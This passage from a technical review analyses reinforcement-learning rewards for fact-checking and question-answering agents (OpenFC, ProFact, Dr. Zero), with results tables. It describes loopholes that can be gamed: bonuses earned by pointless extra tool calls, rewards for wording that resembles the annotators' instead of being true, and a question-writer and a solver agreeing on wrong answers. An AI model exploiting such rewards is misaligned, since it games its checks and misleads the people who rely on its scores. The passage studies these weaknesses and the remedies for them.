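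An agent that is ready to answer after three calls can therefore gain a bonus of up to 0.15 by making a pointless fourth. The published formula also gives the bonus to wrong verdicts, as long as another rollout in the group qualified. There is no sign that the agent padded its searches with duplicates. On QuanTemp++, exact repeats fell from 8.3% of queries before reinforcement learning to 0.2% afterwards.

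The agent first learned from 4,361 examples produced by a larger search agent while GPT-5.1 reviewed the larger agent's steps. The table gives single-run accuracy after that stage and after different kinds of reinforcement learning. Label weights make updates larger for conflicting and NEI claims, as described earlier.

| Training | AVeriTeC | SciFact | QuanTemp++ | ClaimPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
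| Examples only | 66.2% | 69.2% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 71.6% | 81.4% | 73.6% | 52.5% |
| With label weights | 74.0% | 88.8% | 86.3% | 58.8% |
| With tool bonus | 70.6% | 88.8% | 85.7% | 60.0% |
| With both | 75.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 65.6% |

The agent trained on claims from the first three datasets but not from ClaimPlus, a set of 160 recent claims. Plain GRPO raised accuracy on the three training datasets but lowered it by 10 points on ClaimPlus, so some of what the agent learned did not transfer. The full method recovered the loss on ClaimPlus but improved on the first stage by only 3 points.

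Over six datasets, OpenFC averaged 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4 using its own search tool. The lead comes from SciFact and QuanTemp++. On the other four datasets, the two systems are nearly tied, at 61.4% and 61.3%. Matching GPT-5.4 there is still a good result for a small model, especially as GPT-5.4's searches did not go through OpenFC's filters and could have returned published verdicts. The ablations change only the training, so they don't show how much the filters matter.

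OpenFC remained poor at recognising insufficient evidence. It identified only 11% of AVeriTeC's NEI claims, about the same as before reinforcement learning. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims, the share fell from 11% to 6%, though it rose on ClaimPlus and on a set of health claims. Both the reward and the data could explain this weakness. A wrong guess scores no lower than a wrong NEI answer, and only 7% of the claims used for reinforcement learning were NEI.

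### Copying the annotators' questions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, avoided the live web by using the fixed collection of documents that comes with AVeriTeC. Their agent, ProFact, earns a reward at each of three stages:

1. It writes questions that would help check the claim. The reward measures how closely they match the annotators' questions.
2. It searches for evidence and answers each question. The reward measures how closely the question-and-answer pairs match the annotators' pairs.
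3. It gives a verdict and earns 1 if the verdict is correct.

The software matches the agent's items to the annotators' items using METEOR, a score based on shared words. It chooses the pairing with the highest total score, then divides that total by the number of annotators' items.

This table compares training on all three rewards with training on the verdict alone. The AVeriTeC score counts a correct verdict only if the evidence matches the annotators' evidence well enough.

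| Model | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, all three | AVeriTeC score, verdict only | AVeriTeC score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6% | 68.8% | 34.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 70.2% | 31.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 69.6% | 39.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 70.3% | 35.4% | 46.4% |

The gains in accuracy are the stronger result, because accuracy does not depend on wording and rose for all four models. The AVeriTeC score exaggerates the improvement in evidence. The average match for question-and-answer pairs rose by only 2 to 5 points, from about 27 to about 30. That is so close to the cutoff for acceptable evidence, 25, that a small change in wording can move many claims across it.

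This reward is weak because it measures resemblance to the annotators' text instead of truth. Suppose the annotators of the Varn Bridge claim wrote "When did Marta Hellin die? 1929". An agent that writes the same question and answers "1940" matches five of the six words, so it keeps most of the credit even though its mistake would change the verdict. Another agent could lose credit by asking an equally useful question that the annotators did not think of.

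The matching formula also doesn't penalize extra questions, much as extra citations don't lower a hit rate. Yang and colleagues limit the agent to five questions when they evaluate it. The rise in accuracy suggests that ProFact did not exploit these weaknesses badly, but the published scores can't rule out milder exploitation.

### Agents that write their own questions

All the agents above learn from labels that people wrote or checked, but some newer systems produce their own training data. In one of them, Dr. Zero, a question-writer reads source documents and writes questions with answers, and a solver trains to give those answers. To encourage questions that are hard but possible, the question-writer gets the highest reward when the solver matches its answer in exactly one of five attempts. The reward shrinks with each additional match, and it is zero if the solver matches every time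 or never.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *False Frontiers* that the question-writer and the solver came to agree on wrong answers. They call this co-cheating, although it requires no intention to cooperate. Suppose the question-writer wrongly gives "Houston" as the answer to the perfume question. At first the solver never answers "Houston", so the question earns no reward. After training on similar errors from the same document, the solver answers "Houston" once in five attempts. The question now earns the maximum reward, because the reward doesn't distinguish a question with a wrong reference answer from a hard question.

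After training, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check the saved questions and answers against the source documents. False agreement, where both models give the same wrong answer, rose from 0.4% in the first round to 6.1% in the third for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

They tried two remedies. In the first, the model answers each question six times, three times with the source document and three times without, and they keep the question only if the two majority answers agree. The second, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores questions from the other group, and its score sets the question-writer's reward. The main solver still trains on both groups.

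The table shows false agreement in the third round and average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets.

| Method | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B | Accuracy, 4B | Accuracy, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% | 8.8% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| Six-answer check | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.7% | 43.6% |
| CrossFit | 3.0% | 3.7% | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Both | 2.0% | 1.7% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

Answers in the data can be wrong, and the reward spreads these errors by treating agreement as a sign of a good question. Checking the answers helped much less than changing which solver did the scoring. At 4 billion parameters, the accuracy gain from CrossFit is surprisingly large given that false agreement fell by three points. Better questions probably contributed, since the share with correct answers also rose, from 74.7% to 81.9%.

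A test on a fixed set of 3,000 saved questions supports the idea that errors return through shared documents. For the smaller model, splitting the documents cut false agreement from 5.8% to 0.4%. Splitting the questions at random cut it only to 5.0%, because questions from the same document could still land in both groups. Adding a solver trained on the same documents didn't help.

CrossFit used 72% to 79% more computing time than Dr. Zero, although half as much extra training worked nearly as well on the saved questions. It also can't remove errors that both extra solvers learned in their original training, or errors that appear in documents on both sides of the split.
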